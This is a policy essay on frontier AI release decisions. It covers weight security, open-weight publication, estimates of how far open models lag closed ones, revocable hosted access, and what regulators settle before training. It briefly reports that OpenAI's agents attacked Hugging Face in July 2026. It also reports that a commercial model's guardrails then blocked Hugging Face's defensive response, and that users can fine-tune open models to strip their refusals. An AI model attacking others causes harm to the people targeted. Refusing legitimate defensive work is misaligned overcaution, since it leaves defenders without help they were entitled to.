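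Anthropic now has evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture working inside the company, according to CyberScoop. They could check whether the company follows its security rules, even if they cannot simulate an attack by a foreign intelligence service. A regulator would need the results before pretraining begins, because if the evaluators reported weak security only afterwards, someone might already have stolen a checkpoint.

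### Publishing the weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download a copy. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute, the developer permanently loses the ability to monitor how people use the model, ban those who misuse it, improve the safeguards on every copy, or withdraw the model. If it later discovers a serious problem, it can publish a corrected version, but anyone can keep using the old one. Users can also fine-tune the model to remove its original refusals.

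Open release also has benefits. AISI notes that people can run an open model privately, without sending data to its developer, and adapt it to their own work. If a hospital builds on an open model, the developer cannot change or discontinue the hospital's copy. Outside researchers can examine the weights directly, which some safety research requires, including some of AISI's own. Competition also lowers prices, which helps attackers as much as anyone else. One long hacking test cost AISI about $85 with a closed model from Anthropic, an estimated $46 with the Chinese open model GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with another, DeepSeek V4-Pro.

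Open models have also helped defenders. After OpenAI's agents attacked it in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to respond using a commercial model, but the model's guardrails blocked the work. It turned to GLM-5.2 instead, according to The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models*. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, who argues that systems which stop one attack can prevent millions more. It also quotes a critic, Papadatos, who calls this overstated because a criminal gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

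That month, reports that US officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open models started a wider argument. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote a letter against "premature restrictions" on open weights, which more than two dozen companies signed but Anthropic did not. In a statement published by Anthropic, Amodei called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and opposed the ban, partly because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones planning attacks. He wanted every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to pass safety tests before release.

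Both positions suit the companies that hold them, since Nvidia sells the chips that run open models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. But they also disagree about whether broad access helps defenders more than attackers. The letter claimed that it does, while Amodei thought the opposite at least as likely, especially in biology. Tests before release could help answer this for a particular model. With open weights, later tests can't change the outcome because released copies can't be recalled.

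Amodei also says that the tests would have to be global, with China taking part. According to The Next Web, the White House's voluntary review did not cover open models, the only kind whose release nobody can reverse.

### How long one refusal lasts

If a developer refuses to release a model, other developers may later publish one that is just as capable. Several groups have estimated how far the best open models trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects three of Epoch's estimates, two for general ability and one for cybersecurity. AISI has published two estimates, the older one in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

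| Estimate | What it measures | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---:|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | 3 months |
| AISI, December 2025 | General ability, from outside data | 4 to 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

AISI's cybersecurity range combines two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which might take a human expert 20 hours, it got as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. Its 2025 tests had put the lag at 6 to 10 months, so the gap seemed to be narrowing. Epoch's October estimate, which uses a different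 measure and a newer open model, GLM-5.3, gives less reason to think the gap is narrowing.

The true lag may be longer than these figures suggest. The forum post *How far behind are open models* compared public tests with private ones and concluded that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that tests may overstate the gap if an outside company hosts an open model and runs it badly. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open model at its release but still well behind the strongest closed American models.

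Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026. If open models lag by four to seven months, an open equivalent would appear between August and November. AISI warns against using its lag estimates for this kind of forecast, because Mythos Preview was an unusually large jump and open developers might take longer to match it.

The effect of a refusal could also last longer than the measured lag for two other reasons. First, the lag is measured from a closed model's release, but the company may have finished training it months earlier. Second, some open developers catch up by distilling closed models, which Amodei says can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of American ones. They couldn't distil a model that was refused deployment because they couldn't collect its answers, though they could distil a similar model if another company sold access to one.

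The value of the delay depends on how quickly defenders can use it. If they repaired half the remaining vulnerable systems every three months, 40% would still be vulnerable after four months, 20% after seven and 10% after ten. If defence takes years, as Amodei expects for engineered viruses, the delay is worth much less. If the vulnerability halved every three years, 87% of it would remain after seven months.

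Each additional developer that can build a dangerous model makes the model less likely to stay private. If five developers can build it and each has an independent 20% chance of publishing it, the chance that at least one does is 67%. A single company's refusal to publish still gives defenders time, and it may keep that company from causing the harm itself. To keep the model private for years, the rule would have to bind every developer capable of building it.

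### Access that the developer can withdraw

A developer can correct some of its mistakes if it keeps the model on its own servers. The US order of June 2026 could take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline because Anthropic controlled access to them. If Anthropic had published the weights, the order could not have reached copies already outside the company.

The same control makes customers dependent on the developer and its government. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence institute RUSI, sees the June order as a direct example of the control the United States can exert over any AI company that offers powerful models to the public. A foreign hospital or ministry could reasonably respond by choosing an open model, because no government or developer can withdraw it. Governments that withdraw access too readily may therefore push users towards open models.

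Hosted access also makes theft more likely if the developer has to keep copies of the weights at many data centres to serve customers around the world. If each site has an independent 0.5% chance of a theft in a year, the chance of at least one theft rises from 0.5% with one site to almost 10% with 20. A developer can delay that increase by first serving a small group of customers from one well-protected site.

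### What to settle before training

When a model would be dangerous if copied, a regulator has to settle most questions about release before it approves the training run. The regulator needs to know by then where every copy will be, who will have access, and whether outsiders have tested the model's security against the attackers most likely to want it. The permit should specify whether the developer may ever publish the weights and what the developer must do with them if release is refused after a later review.

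If the developer plans to publish the weights, the review before training should assume that users will remove the model's refusals and give it better tools. A second review could still stop publication if the model proved more dangerous than expected. But the developer might then be unable to protect the model from theft, because it had never planned to keep the weights private.

Since the model's abilities are still uncertain at that point, the regulator can require strong security at first and relax it if later checkpoints prove harmless. Starting with weak security and strengthening it later would not recover a checkpoint that someone had already stolen. Strict requirements would delay some harmless models, and requiring SL5 today would probably stop every training run it covered. A regulator should therefore require SL5 only for models whose theft by a state could be catastrophic, and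 accept that for now this amounts to a ban on training them.

Once the weights are secure, a release review can focus on which customers may use the model, which functions they get and how strict the classifiers are. The developer can change all of these later, as long as it keeps the model on its own servers.
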